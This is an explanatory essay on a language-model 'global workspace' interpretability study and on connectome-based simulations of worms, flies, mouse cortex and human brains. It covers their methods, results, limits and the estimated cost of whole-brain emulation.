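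Researchers get stronger evidence when they change a network's activity and see what happens. Gurnee and colleagues did this when looking for a global workspace. According to global workspace theory, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, and a small amount of information enters a shared workspace that makes it available to all of them. People can report and reason about what is in the workspace, but they are unaware of the rest of the brain's processing.

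Gurnee and colleagues began with concepts that the model was ready to put into words. For each layer *ℓ* of the network, they calculated how a small change in its activity *h<sub>ℓ</sub>* would affect the activity *h*<sub>final</sub> in the last layer, from which the model chooses its words:

*J<sub>ℓ</sub>* = E[∂*h*<sub>final</sub>/∂*h<sub>ℓ</sub>*]

E is an average over a thousand texts and over present and later positions in each. Averaging isolates what the model could output in general from what it outputs in one particular text. The researchers called the resulting set of concepts the J-space. It accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in a layer's activity.

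The researchers had selected these concepts only because the model could report them, but they turned out to have other properties of a workspace. In one experiment, the model read a Spanish passage and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then said the passage was in French, and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello and the franc as the old currency. But when it simply continued the passage, it kept writing in Spanish. When the researchers suppressed the whole J-space, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with multi-step reasoning.

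Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the brain theory, welcomed the result in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of responses that Anthropic invited. They suggest that a workspace may be a universal way to achieve flexible thinking, but they also list important differences between brains and transformers. The brain sustains its workspace with feedback loops, which a transformer lacks within a single pass, and probably uses dedicated cells for it. Information also enters the brain's workspace suddenly. Activity from a faint stimulus dies away, while a slightly stronger stimulus sets off activity across the cortex after about a quarter of a second. Gurnee and colleagues later found that the J-space settles abruptly on one reading of ambiguous input, a similar but inconclusive result.

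Patrick Butlin and colleagues at Eleos AI Research, which studies whether AI systems could be conscious, were less sure that the model has one workspace. The concepts might be available for many separate reasons. The method selects concepts that affect what the model says, so their wide effects are not very surprising. Gurnee and colleagues also had no evidence of the specialised modules that a workspace is supposed to connect.

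Nanda, who works for a competitor of Anthropic, repeated the main findings on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He was convinced that models keep intermediate results in a shared store, but took no strong position on the comparison with the brain. He had expected such a store for reasons unrelated to the brain. A network that reasons in several steps has to keep its intermediate results somewhere, and a common format is efficient if many circuits use the same result.

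His explanation makes the finding weaker support for the details of the brain theory, because any system that reasons in steps might develop something similar. For the same reason, the finding is more interesting as evidence about principles, which are supposed to work in any material. The researchers used a theory from neuroscience to decide what to look for, but the model had acquired its shared store in training, without anyone designing it.

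## Simulations built from wiring maps of worms and flies

Simulations of worms and flies start from measurements of the animal's nervous system, whereas language models acquired their abilities without anyone measuring a brain. Researchers map the neurons and synapses, turn the map into equations, run the equations on a computer, and see how much of the animal's behaviour appears.

The usual procedure is as follows:

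1. Researchers stain the nervous system with heavy metals, so that its cells show up under an electron microscope.
2. They cut it into slices, often only tens of nanometres thick, and photograph every slice.
3. Software traces each neuron from one image to the next, and people correct its mistakes.
4. The researchers count the synapses between each pair of neurons and give each connection a sign, plus if it excites the receiving neuron and minus if it inhibits it.
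5. They choose equations for how a neuron responds to its inputs.
6. They set the parameters.
7. If they want to see behaviour, they connect some neurons to simulated senses and others to a simulated body.

Correcting the software's mistakes is slow. According to Mineault, it took 33 person-years for the first complete map of an adult fly's brain. But Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in the original worm project to roughly $100 in recent projects on young zebrafish.

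Researchers measure the synapse counts, but the later steps rely increasingly on inference. Electron microscopy reveals very little about the molecules at a synapse, such as receptors, that help determine its strength. It also misses most of the ion channels that determine how easily a neuron fires.

### The calculation for one neuron

Most of these simulations use a very simple model called the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It adds up its inputs, gradually loses the voltage they produce, and fires if the voltage reaches a threshold. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used it for all 127,400 neurons in their model of a fruit fly's brain. Each neuron follows two equations:

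d*v*/d*t* = (*g* − (*v* − *V*<sub>rest</sub>)) / *T*

d*g*/d*t* = −*g*/*τ*

Here *v* is the neuron's voltage, and *V*<sub>rest</sub> is the voltage it returns to without input, −52 millivolts (mV). *T* sets how quickly *v* changes and is 20 milliseconds. *g* is the input still acting on the neuron, and it fades at a rate set by *τ*, which is 5 milliseconds. When another neuron fires, after a short delay *g* rises by 0.275 mV for every synapse between the two if the connection excites, or falls by the same amount if it inhibits. If *v* reaches −45 mV, the neuron fires and *v* returns to −52 mV.

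Suppose a resting neuron receives one spike through 100 excitatory synapses, so *g* jumps to 27.5 mV. A computer that works in steps of one millisecond then calculates:

- change in *v* = (27.5 − 0) / 20 = 1.375 mV, so *v* rises to about −50.6 mV
- change in *g* = −27.5 / 5 = −5.5 mV, so *g* falls to 22 mV

If the computer continues the calculation, using finer steps for accuracy, *v* peaks about 4.3 mV above its resting value after 9 milliseconds and then falls back. The neuron fires only if *v* rises by 7 mV, so one such spike is not enough, but two arriving together would be. The simulation repeats this calculation for every neuron in the brain.

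### The worm

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long, and its usual form, the hermaphrodite, has 302 neurons. John White, Sydney Brenner and their colleagues published its wiring in 1986. Researchers can identify the same neurons in every worm, and most of the connections are the same too. But *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* notes that the original map had a large gap in the nerve cord along the worm's belly. Some researchers filled the gap by assuming that the neurons mapped there were typical of the rest.

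Forty years later, no simulated worm does everything a real one does. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, built a detailed model of the worm's body, including its muscles, and separate models of its neurons. The simulated body crawled and swam convincingly, but in its best-known demonstrations the programmers drove the muscles with a preset wave of signals instead of the simulated nervous system.

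BAAIWorm, which a group in Beijing published in 2024, did connect the two. It models 136 of the neurons in much more detail than a leaky integrate-and-fire model does, including their branching shapes. The simulated worm senses an attractive chemical and moves towards it in a zigzag, as real worms do. However, the researchers had adjusted the connections until the neurons' activity resembled recordings from living worms, so the wiring map alone did not produce this result.

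### Signals that the worm's wiring does not predict

The best test of what can be predicted from the worm's wiring came from Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*. They bred worms whose neurons respond to a pulse of light and glow when active. They stimulated one neuron at a time, every 30 seconds, while recording the others in the head. The combined results from 113 worms covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these pairs, or 6%, stimulating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other.

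Randi and colleagues compared these responses with a simulation based on the connectome. They simulated the whole network because a signal can travel from one neuron to another through several intermediate ones. Neurons with a direct connection were more likely to affect each other, and pairs with strong predicted responses tended to respond more. But many directly connected pairs showed no effect, and some pairs responded strongly when the simulation predicted almost no response. The simulation predicted the size of each response less accurately than assuming the same average response for every pair.

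The signs and strengths of the simulated connections might have been wrong, so Randi and colleagues fitted them to their own measurements without adding new connections. The match improved but was still poor, which suggested that some signals were not travelling through the mapped connections.

Neurons can also release small proteins called neuropeptides, which drift through the surrounding fluid to cells with the right receptors. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that can't release neuropeptides normally, and the responses matched the wiring somewhat better. One neuron, called RID, has only a few weak connections, yet stimulating it in normal worms activated many other cells. Based on the wiring, three of these cell types should not have responded, and in the mutants their responses were weaker or absent. The researchers found 53 pairs of neurons that seemed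 to communicate only through neuropeptides, and some of the signals arrived in less than a second.

Anyone copying a worm therefore needs to know which neurons release which neuropeptides and which neurons can detect them. Biologists can get much of this from data on which genes each cell uses. In most of the 53 pairs, one cell makes a neuropeptide that the other has a receptor for.

These figures may overstate the mismatch in healthy worms. The genetic changes made the animals sluggish, the researchers held them still, and the simulation relied on common assumptions about timing that could be wrong. The pairs with synapses but no response, and the responses to RID, are a problem for the wiring map under any assumptions about timing.

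Modellers can now try to reproduce these measurements. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) simulates the experiment for a core group of neurons that control forward and backward movement, so that readers can compare the simulated responses with the real ones. Even a model that matched the real responses would not be a copy of any one worm, because Randi and colleagues pooled data from over a hundred animals.

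### One constant for a fly's whole brain

Shiu and colleagues got surprisingly good predictions from a fly simulation based only on wiring, though Randi's results might suggest that such a simulation would be useless. They gave every neuron the same threshold, timing and resting voltage, which they took from earlier studies of flies. The only number they fitted was the 0.275 mV that each synapse contributes. They chose it so that strong stimulation of the sugar-sensing neurons would produce about 80% of the maximum firing in MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube.

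MN9's response to sugar is therefore partly built in, but it still depends on the wiring. The real connectome activated MN9 in every run, while only 1 of 100 versions with shuffled connection strengths did.

To test the model more widely, Shiu and colleagues used flies in which they could switch on one type of neuron at a time with light. They tried 106 types from the brain's feeding region and watched for the part of the proboscis that MN9 lifts:

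| | Flies extended it | Flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted none | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. But most types do nothing to the proboscis, so always predicting no movement would have been right 87% of the time. More impressively, 10 of the 11 types it predicted would move the proboscis did so.

The model also made unexpected predictions. Biologists thought that taste neurons called Ir94e attracted flies to low levels of salt. In the model, they suppressed MN9, though not enough to cancel a strong sugar signal. Shiu and colleagues then activated these neurons in real flies, which became less likely to extend the proboscis to weak sugar water but still extended it to strong sugar water.

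In a second circuit, which makes a fly clean its antennae, two groups of touch neurons connect directly to the same cell, with 103 and 78 synapses. In the model, only the first group strongly activated the cell, and recordings from flies showed the same result. The second group also excites three neurons that seem to inhibit the cell. Simulating the whole network was useful here because the direct connections alone would have suggested that both groups activate the cell.

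Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check, 91% were consistent with experiments. Excluding the 106 tests of the proboscis, the figure was 84%. The mistakes had plausible causes. No neuron in the model fires without input, whereas many real neurons fire all the time. If a cell called Phantom normally makes a fly feed by silencing another inhibitory cell, the model will miss this effect because the other cell is already silent. The model also lacks neuropeptides, which Usnea, one of the cells behind the incorrect predictions, appears to use.

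Another weak point is the sign of each connection, meaning whether it excites or inhibits the receiving neuron. Software predicts which chemical messenger a synapse uses from its appearance. Shiu and colleagues treated glutamate, the likely messenger of about a quarter of the fly's neurons, as inhibitory. But glutamate can also excite in flies, and nobody can yet predict which it does at each connection across the brain. When the researchers treated it as excitatory, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model, and the share of false alarms in the proboscis test rose from 1% to 16%.

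Errors in synaptic strength mattered much less. Accuracy fell only to 88% when every synapse was 30% stronger, and to 85% when every synapse was 30% weaker and the researchers increased the sensory input to compensate. As with the lobster's rhythm, the behaviour does not depend on exact values, so a model with the wrong strengths could pass most of these tests.

Shiu and colleagues tested their model on feeding and antennal grooming in one-second runs. They did not expect its firing rates to be accurate and mostly compared one condition with another. The model has no hunger or other internal states, and its synapses never change, so it cannot learn. Its success in two short reflexes is weak evidence that it could simulate flight, courtship or memory.

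### Training the wiring to see motion

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues found the missing parameters in another way. Their 2024 model covers 64 cell types in the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. They took the connections and the number of synapses in each from the connectome. They gave all cells of the same type the same properties, which left 734 unknown parameters for tens of thousands of neurons.

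They adjusted those numbers by backpropagation until the network could work out how each part of a scene was moving in short video clips. They gave it no recordings from flies, but many of its cells came to respond as the real ones do, including two well-known types that fire when something moves in a particular direction.

This approach mixes the two routes to brain-like behaviour. The connections come from measuring a brain, as they would in a copy, but the remaining parameters come from a claim about what the circuit is for, the level of explanation Marr considered most important. Combining the two works well because few parameter settings let that particular wiring detect motion.

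Training produces values that let the network perform its task, though, and these may not be the fly's own. Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 networks from different starting values, and the networks did not all reach the same solution. The method also needs a task that someone can define. Every fly has to detect motion, but training on a task that all flies share can't supply an individual's memories, such as one fly's memory of finding food beside a particular smell.

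### Eon Systems' fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released videos of a simulated fly that walks to food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, called it "a real uploaded animal". Futurism quoted his co-founder, Alex Wissner-Gross, calling it "a copy of a biological brain". According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years.

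A technical post that followed, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), was much more cautious. Shiu now works for the company, and the fly uses his 2024 model for its brain. The program repeats the following loop every 15 milliseconds:

1. Events in the virtual world activate particular sensory neurons. Sugar on a leg activates taste neurons, for example, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae.
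2. The brain model calculates how the rest of the brain responds.
3. The program reads a few of the neurons that carry commands out of the brain, including two for turning and one for walking forwards.
4. Separate controllers turn those commands into movements of a simulated body with 87 joints. Their developers had trained them to imitate the walking of real flies.
5. The movement changes what the fly senses next.

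A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body. Eon's engineers used a few of them and set by hand how strongly each affects movement. They also added Lappalainen and colleagues' visual model, but they call its activity somewhat "decorative" because it hardly affects what the simulated fly does.

Eon compares its method to predicting what a car will do from the positions of the steering wheel, accelerator and brake. The comparison is fair, but viewers of the video mostly see the fly's moving body, which corresponds to the car. The brain model helps decide when the fly turns, stops or eats, while the trained controllers produce the realistic leg movements. Wissner-Gross had written that the fly was "not a reinforcement learning policy mimicking biology", which is reasonable as a description of the brain model but misleading about the walking.

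TechYes' *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026) reproduces a rebuttal from The Verge. Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard, said that a claim of this size needed a full description of the method and a comparison with real flies using clearly defined measures. He added that "the fly does not fly". Aran Nayebi said Eon was "not even close" to capturing a fly's full brain, because its model lacked neurotransmitters and the strengths of the connections. He was right about the connection strengths but too harsh about the neurotransmitters, since the model includes predicted ones. The Verge also pointed out that Eon had combined data from several different animals.

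Andregg had claimed "91% behavior accuracy", but neither The Verge's reporter nor Bates could find an explanation of the figure. It matches the share of Shiu's 2024 predictions that agreed with experiments. If that is its source, the figure comes from tests of the brain model without a body, many of them about which neurons respond to which, and doesn't measure how closely the fly in the video behaves like a real one.

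*The digital sphinx*, by Bing Brunton and her colleagues at the University of Washington, shows why realistic walking is weak evidence. The team connected a simulated worm nervous system to a simulated fly body, then used reinforcement learning to train an artificial network to link the two. The fly walked, although worms have no legs. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga says that any random network connected to Eon's fly body in this way might also produce walking.

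Eon could answer this by running its simulated fly with shuffled connections, as Shiu and colleagues did for the response to sugar. If the fly still walked but no longer stopped to eat at the right moment, that would show the original wiring was responsible for the stopping. Eon had not published such a comparison with its videos.

Andregg stood by his claim and said that there are different levels of uploading. Shiu told The Transmitter that it was fair to say "this is not a full blown copy of a fly", and that he would rather call it a digital twin or an embodied model. "Embodied model" is accurate, but the claim to have uploaded an animal was marketing. Connecting a brain model to a body is still useful because it lets researchers find out which outputs matter.

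### The male fly and the video games

One complaint about Eon's fly, also made in *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, was that it did not model the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. This cord connects the brain to the muscles of the legs and wings, and the connectome Eon used did not include it.

In September 2026 the Janelia Research Campus, Google and the University of Cambridge published a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system. Virtual Fly Brain's *The first complete map of a male fly's entire central nervous system* (2026) explains that it joins the brain, the parts that process vision and the nerve cord in one diagram, so researchers can follow a signal from the eyes to the motor circuits. Infobae's *Google creó el mapa del cerebro de una mosca* (2026) reports that the map contains more than 166,000 neurons of 11,691 types and about 125 million synaptic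 connections. The researchers compared it with an earlier female map and found 262 cell types that only one sex has and another 114 that occur in both sexes but connect differently.

Within days, programmers had connected simulations of the map to video games. Alex Wormuth, a software engineer, linked one to the shooting game *Doom*. His program converts each frame into signals for 3,335 cells in the fly's eye that detect brightness and 811 that detect colour, then converts the activity of other neurons into turning, moving and shooting. Other programmers used simulations to play the rhythm game *Beat Saber* and to control Super Mario, who repeatedly jumped into a wall. Business Standard's *From dancing to playing poker* (2026) describes a simulated fly that learned to parallel park a car after hundreds of failed attempts.

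Mineault looked at the code for those demonstrations where it was public and concluded that most do not run a full loop from sensation to movement. Some programmers trained a flexible program to interpret the simulated brain's activity. Others used backpropagation to train the connections, which changed the wiring they had copied from the fly. In both cases, he writes, "the connectome is beside the point". The programmer who made the *Beat Saber* fly said that he had trained it heavily on one song and that it could not play others.

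A trained interpreter can do this if it has enough adjustable weights. Suppose a programmer records 1,000 neurons at 100 moments in a song and wants a particular move at each moment. The interpreter multiplies each neuron's activity by a weight and adds up the results, so it has 1,000 weights to adjust and only 100 moves to match. As long as the 100 patterns of activity differ enough, some set of weights will produce every move correctly. This would work just as well with random wiring, and the weights would be useless for the next song.

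Wormuth's project is more interesting because he tried to make the fly learn as real flies do. When its character takes damage, the program activates two dopamine neurons, which change the strength of nearly 4,200 connections in the mushroom body, the fly's memory centre. But according to Playground.ru's *Муху-дрозофилу научили играть в DOOM*, he warns that he has no evidence that the fly learns to survive longer, and that an earlier version failed tests of simple conditioning. He also had to decide which neurons would fire the gun. IlSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM* (2026) points out that such links between neurons and game controls do not reproduce how the insect controls its own movements.

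Mineault still thinks the new map could change a lot, because researchers can now use the fly's own nerve cord to move a simulated body. To do so, they would have to get the neurons and muscles to work together without a trained controller masking errors.

### A typical fly and a particular fly

Most press coverage of these projects asked whether the simulations were detailed enough to count as a fly, and paid much less attention to which fly they represented. The wiring in Shiu's model comes from one female, so the model is individual in that respect. But its neurons all have the same properties, which come from experiments on other flies. Shiu and colleagues also tested the model's predictions on other flies, because an animal's behaviour can't be tested after its brain has been sliced up.

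The model's successes are therefore evidence of a good generic simulation, as are those of the worm models, Lappalainen's model of the visual system and Eon's fly. None of their builders checked a simulation against what an individual animal had learned. In *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, Carboncopies, a group that works on brain emulation, asks researchers to agree on criteria for success before anyone claims an upload again.

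Sandberg and Bostrom suggested training an animal before scanning it. Flies would suit this test because they easily learn to avoid a smell paired with an electric shock. Researchers could train one fly to avoid smell A and another to avoid smell B, check that both had learned, and then map their brains. A second team, without knowing which fly was which, would build a simulation from each map and present both smells to each simulation. If each simulation avoided the smell its fly had been trained to avoid, and the result held up with more flies, the researchers would have recovered a memory from an individual brain. The memory would be very simple, but recovering it would be much stronger evidence of copying than a video of a fly walking to a banana.

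The test could fail even with perfect maps. Biologists have found that this kind of learning weakens particular synapses in the mushroom body, and a synapse can weaken without disappearing. Models like Shiu's calculate the strength of a connection by counting its synapses, so two flies with different memories could end up with the same simulation.

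## What copying a mouse or human brain would take

A mouse's brain has about 70 million neurons, roughly 500 times as many as a fruit fly's, and a human brain has about 86 billion. Copying either brain has the same requirements as copying a fly's. Most of them get more expensive as the brain gets larger, but recording the neurons' activity also runs into physical limits.

### Choosing a level of detail

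In their 2008 report, Sandberg and Bostrom divided possible brain models into eleven levels of detail. The coarsest has only functional modules, and the finest includes quantum interactions between molecules. For seven levels in between, they estimated the computing power needed to run a human brain as follows:

| Level | What the model tracks | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Population model | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10<sup>15</sup> |
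| Spiking network | Each neuron's spikes and the state of each synapse | 10<sup>18</sup> |
| Electrophysiology | Also the voltages, currents and ion channels in separate parts of each neuron | 10<sup>22</sup> |
| Metabolome | Also the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Proteome | Also the concentrations of proteins and the activity of genes | 10<sup>26</sup> |
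| Protein complexes | Also how proteins join together | 10<sup>27</sup> |
| Distribution of complexes | Also where in the cell these complexes are | 10<sup>30</sup> |

Simulating a brain with 10<sup>15</sup> synapses as a spiking network takes 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, if the computer updates each synapse 1,000 times a second and each update takes one operation. A model at the next level of detail divides every neuron into compartments and solves several equations for each compartment, which takes 10,000 times as many operations.

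Even within the range that most participants in the Oxford workshop favoured, from spiking networks to the metabolome, the computing power required varies ten-million-fold.

Choosing a very detailed level doesn't avoid the problem, because each more detailed level requires more measurements. There may also be no sharp boundary between enough detail and too little. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, point out that modellers can simplify a model neuron with thousands of compartments step by step. The model's errors grow gradually, and there is no established rule for how many compartments are enough.

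Some details may matter more for an individual copy than for a generic simulation. Linssen and Koene give the example of COMT, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine in the front of the brain. People with one common variant of its gene tend to have slightly better working memory. A simulation without the enzyme might still work like a human brain but miss this small difference between people. A modeller could reproduce the difference by changing how long dopamine acts, but would first need to know which variant the person had.

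Zanichelli and colleagues propose collecting wiring, molecular and activity data from the same individual worms, young zebrafish and flies, then finding out by experiment which details a faithful emulation needs. The plan is sensible, though a detail that makes no difference in a fly could still matter in a mammal.

### One cubic millimetre of mouse cortex

The most complete attempt to both record and map neurons in a mammal covers a cubic millimetre of one mouse's visual cortex, about 0.2% of its brain. The MICrONS consortium, funded by an American intelligence research agency, published the results in 2025. The researchers recorded about 75,000 neurons over six days, for nearly 20 hours in total. They then sliced the tissue and photographed it with electron microscopes, which produced more than a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of images.

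The cube contains about 120,000 neurons, and software found 523 million synapses between them. By January 2025, people had corrected the tracings of axons, or output fibres, for only about 1,700 of the neurons.

Because the researchers recorded and mapped the same cells, they could compare activity with wiring. They found that neurons with similar responses to videos were more likely to connect than their positions alone would explain. This tendency is useful to someone looking for general principles, but less useful for copying a brain, because it does not determine whether two particular neurons in one mouse are connected.

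A related project predicted the neurons' activity without using the wiring map. Wang and colleagues trained an artificial network on 900 minutes of neural recordings from mice watching videos, and it accurately predicted how the neurons would respond to new videos. The network is a simulation rather than an emulation because it does not contain the mouse's circuits.

The cube is also far from a working copy of even that small piece of brain. Many inputs to its neurons come from outside the cube, along axons that the map cuts off at the edge. The recordings took only six to ten measurements a second, too few to separate spikes a few milliseconds apart.

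The largest comparable human sample came from an epilepsy operation. It has about the same volume, roughly a millionth of a human brain. Software identified about 16,000 neurons and 150 million synapses in it, but the first release included only 104 corrected cells.

### From a cubic millimetre to a whole brain

Zanichelli and colleagues' figures allow a rough calculation of what it would take to map a whole brain. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, a cubic millimetre is 100,000 units long in each direction and contains 10<sup>15</sup> units of volume, called voxels. Each voxel takes two bytes to store. One of the fastest electron microscopes, which scans with 91 beams at once, captures up to 200 million voxels a second over long periods, and microscope time costs $1,000 to $5,000 an hour. Multiplying by volume gives:

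| | One cubic millimetre | Mouse brain (500 mm³) | Human brain (1.2 million mm³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 2 petabytes | 1,000 petabytes | 2.4 million petabytes |
| Time on one microscope | 58 days | 79 years | 190,000 years |
| Cost of microscope time | $1.4–7 million | $0.7–3.5 billion | $1.7–8.3 trillion |

Twenty such microscopes could scan a mouse brain in about four years, which would be expensive but plausible. Scanning a human brain in ten years would take 19,000 of them. The images would fill about 15% of the world's estimated digital storage in 2025. Storage is an easier problem than scanning, because software can already compress such images 128-fold without making neurons harder to trace later.

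Correcting the map could cost even more. For a typical large neuron in the mouse cortex, a person needs about 40 hours to correct just the nearby part of the axon. At $10 an hour, this would cost $400 per neuron, or $3.4 billion for the 8.6 million neurons in the mouse neocortex and $6.4 trillion for the 16 billion in the human cortex.

These figures could fall quickly. PATHFINDER, an AI system, lets people correct 84 times as much tissue in the same time, according to its developers' 2025 preprint. If that speedup held everywhere, correction would cost about $40 million for the mouse's neocortex and $76 billion for the human cortex. Nobody has shown that it does, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace.

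Long axons are especially hard to trace because one mistake can attach everything beyond it to the wrong cell. If the slices are 20 nanometres thick, an axon one millimetre long crosses 50,000 images. Software that made an average of one error per 100,000 images would trace that axon correctly about 61% of the time. It would almost never correctly trace a ten-centimetre axon, and some axons in the human brain are that long.

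One solution is to give each neuron a molecular barcode. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, used viruses to make mouse neurons produce random combinations of 18 proteins, which researchers can stain and photograph. If software loses track of a neuron at a gap, it can find the neuron again by looking for the same combination on the other side. In a small piece of the hippocampus, this made automatic tracing eight times as accurate as it was with a single colour. To use the method on a person, doctors would have to get viruses into nearly every neuron while the person was alive, but one of the better viruses reaches only 5–20% of brain cells when injected into the bloodstream.

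Several American teams are working towards the next goal, which is to map ten cubic millimetres of mouse brain. According to the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, researchers expect a complete map of a mouse brain to take another 10 to 15 years. A human map would be 2,400 times as large, so more funding won't be enough without much cheaper methods.

### Activity that nobody can record

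Researchers have to record from a living brain all at once, so they can't divide the work among many microscopes and spread it over time, as they can with slices of dead tissue. Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can't distinguish individual cells more than about 1.5 millimetres below the surface. The largest recordings from mice cover about a million neurons near the surface, sampled twice a second.

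Recordings from people are much smaller. During brain operations, surgeons have used a fine probe to record up to about 100 neurons at once, usually for 10 to 20 minutes. Zanichelli and colleagues think recording every neuron in a human brain will never be possible.

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's work suggests that a few recordings may be enough, but only if researchers already know the strength of every connection. For a mouse or a person, most of the missing parameters would have to come from the preserved tissue.

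### Inferring parameters from molecules

Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics*, set out a plan for predicting the missing parameters from structure and molecules, as Zanichelli and colleagues also suggest. They would train a program to do this in four steps:

1. Researchers stimulate living tissue, or change it with drugs, and record how its synapses and neurons respond.
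2. They preserve the same tissue and photograph its structure and many of its proteins.
3. They train the program to predict the recorded responses from the photographs.
4. They apply it to brains in which nobody has recorded those responses.

The program would need recordings from enough examples of each kind of part, not from every circuit. Kording and colleagues think these recordings would have to cover hundreds of classes of synapse and many types of cell, each tested under several conditions. The program would give a range of likely values for every parameter instead of a single number.

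Some evidence suggests that this could work. In the mouse's touch area, for example, the size of a synapse predicts its strength fairly well. But synapses that look alike can behave differently, which is why Kording and colleagues want to photograph the proteins too. A photograph of dead tissue can't show which chemicals were altering the neurons' behaviour at a particular moment. At best, the molecules could show how a neuron would respond to such chemicals.

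Unlike Lappalainen and colleagues' approach, the method doesn't require knowing what a circuit is for, which nobody knows for most of the human brain.

Kording and colleagues want to test the program at three scales, using tests agreed in advance. It should predict the response of single synapses, then the firing of whole cells, and then the activity of circuits after a drug or a flash of light that was not in its training data. They suggest starting with the retina, the tissue that Moravec used for his estimate, because researchers can control the light going in and record the spikes coming out. They write that "the program fails" if the method fails there.

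Success in the retina would be weaker evidence about copying a person, because people don't store what they learn there. Researchers also don't know how much error a memory could survive. Suppose a neuron receives input from 100 equally strong synapses, and the program misjudges the strength of each by about 50%. The total would be off by only about 5% if the errors are independent, because they mostly cancel, but it would be 50% too high if the program overestimates every synapse by 50%. A memory that depends on a few unusually strong synapses could be lost even if the errors are independent.

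This is only a proposal for now, because the necessary training data do not exist. MICrONS has recordings and structure for the same cells, but it lacks data on proteins and direct measurements of synapses.

### Large simulations

Computing power is the requirement closest to being met. For models with one to five compartments per neuron, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse neuron takes up to 4 million operations a second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. A simulation of a mouse brain would then fit on four to eight of the best graphics processors of 2025. If human neurons needed no more than that, simulating a human brain would take about 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second and 4,500 to 9,000 such processors, well within the size of the clusters that train AI models.

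This is far less than Sandberg and Bostrom's 10<sup>22</sup> for electrophysiology, mainly because it includes so few compartments. It also leaves out the long-term changes in synapses that store new memories. Moving data is now a bigger obstacle than calculation. A leading supercomputer of 2024 was about 42,000 times as fast as one of 2004 but had only 540 times as much memory.

Several teams have simulated networks with as many neurons as a large part of a brain. In 2021, Japanese researchers published a model of the human cerebellum, and in 2024, Lu and colleagues in China published a model with as many neurons as a whole human brain. In November 2025, a team from the Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese institutions presented a simulation of the entire mouse cortex on Fugaku, one of the world's fastest supercomputers.

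| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Time to simulate one second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human cerebellum (2021) | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | 578 seconds |
| Human brain (Lu and colleagues, 2024) | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 65–119 seconds |
| Mouse cortex (2025) | About 9 million | 26 billion | About 32 seconds |

The mouse simulation has the fewest neurons but is probably the most realistic, because it divides each neuron into compartments, while the other two represent each neuron as a single point. Also in 2025, researchers at Jülich in Germany reported that a network of 20 billion simple neurons, about as many as in the human cortex, could run on their new supercomputer JUPITER.

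Neuron counts measure computing capacity. A programmer could randomly shuffle every connection in one of these simulations, and it would still have the same number of neurons and run at about the same speed.

Lu and colleagues' model shows how little of a large simulation may come from measurements of neurons. They used brain scans to estimate how strongly each 3-millimetre block of tissue connects to the others, then filled in the individual connections at random within those limits. They gave each neuron in the cortex 1,000 input synapses on average, although real ones have about 10,000. They set the connection strengths by adjusting the model until its activity resembled a functional scan, which averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons. The match was good, with a correlation of 0.75 across the cortex, but a huge number of different networks would match such averages equally well.

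Even a model built from detailed recordings can match one measurement and fail to match another. In 2020, the Allen Institute published a model of the mouse's visual cortex that reproduced the firing rates of many kinds of neuron. Three years later, researchers found that the model's electrical currents did not match recordings from mice. To match them, the researchers had to change the model's connection strengths and add feedback from other brain areas.

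### The Blue Brain and Human Brain Projects

The neuroscientist Henry Markram started the Blue Brain Project in 2005 at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, using an IBM supercomputer. In 2009 he told a conference audience that his team could build a human brain in ten years.

In 2015 Markram and more than 80 colleagues published a simulation of about 0.3 cubic millimetres of a young rat's cortex. It had about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. The team had no wiring map, so they worked from a sample of cells:

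1. They recorded the shapes and electrical behaviour of real neurons and sorted them into types.
2. They filled the simulated volume with copies of these cells at the densities found in rats.
3. They placed possible synapses wherever the branches of two cells came close together.
4. They removed most of these until the numbers matched measurements.

The simulated tissue reproduced several experimental results that the team had not used to build it. It also switched between synchronised and irregular activity when they changed the calcium level. This was good evidence that a limited sample of data can produce a plausible generic circuit. But no rat ever had those particular connections, and the circuit was not attached to a body or trained to do anything.

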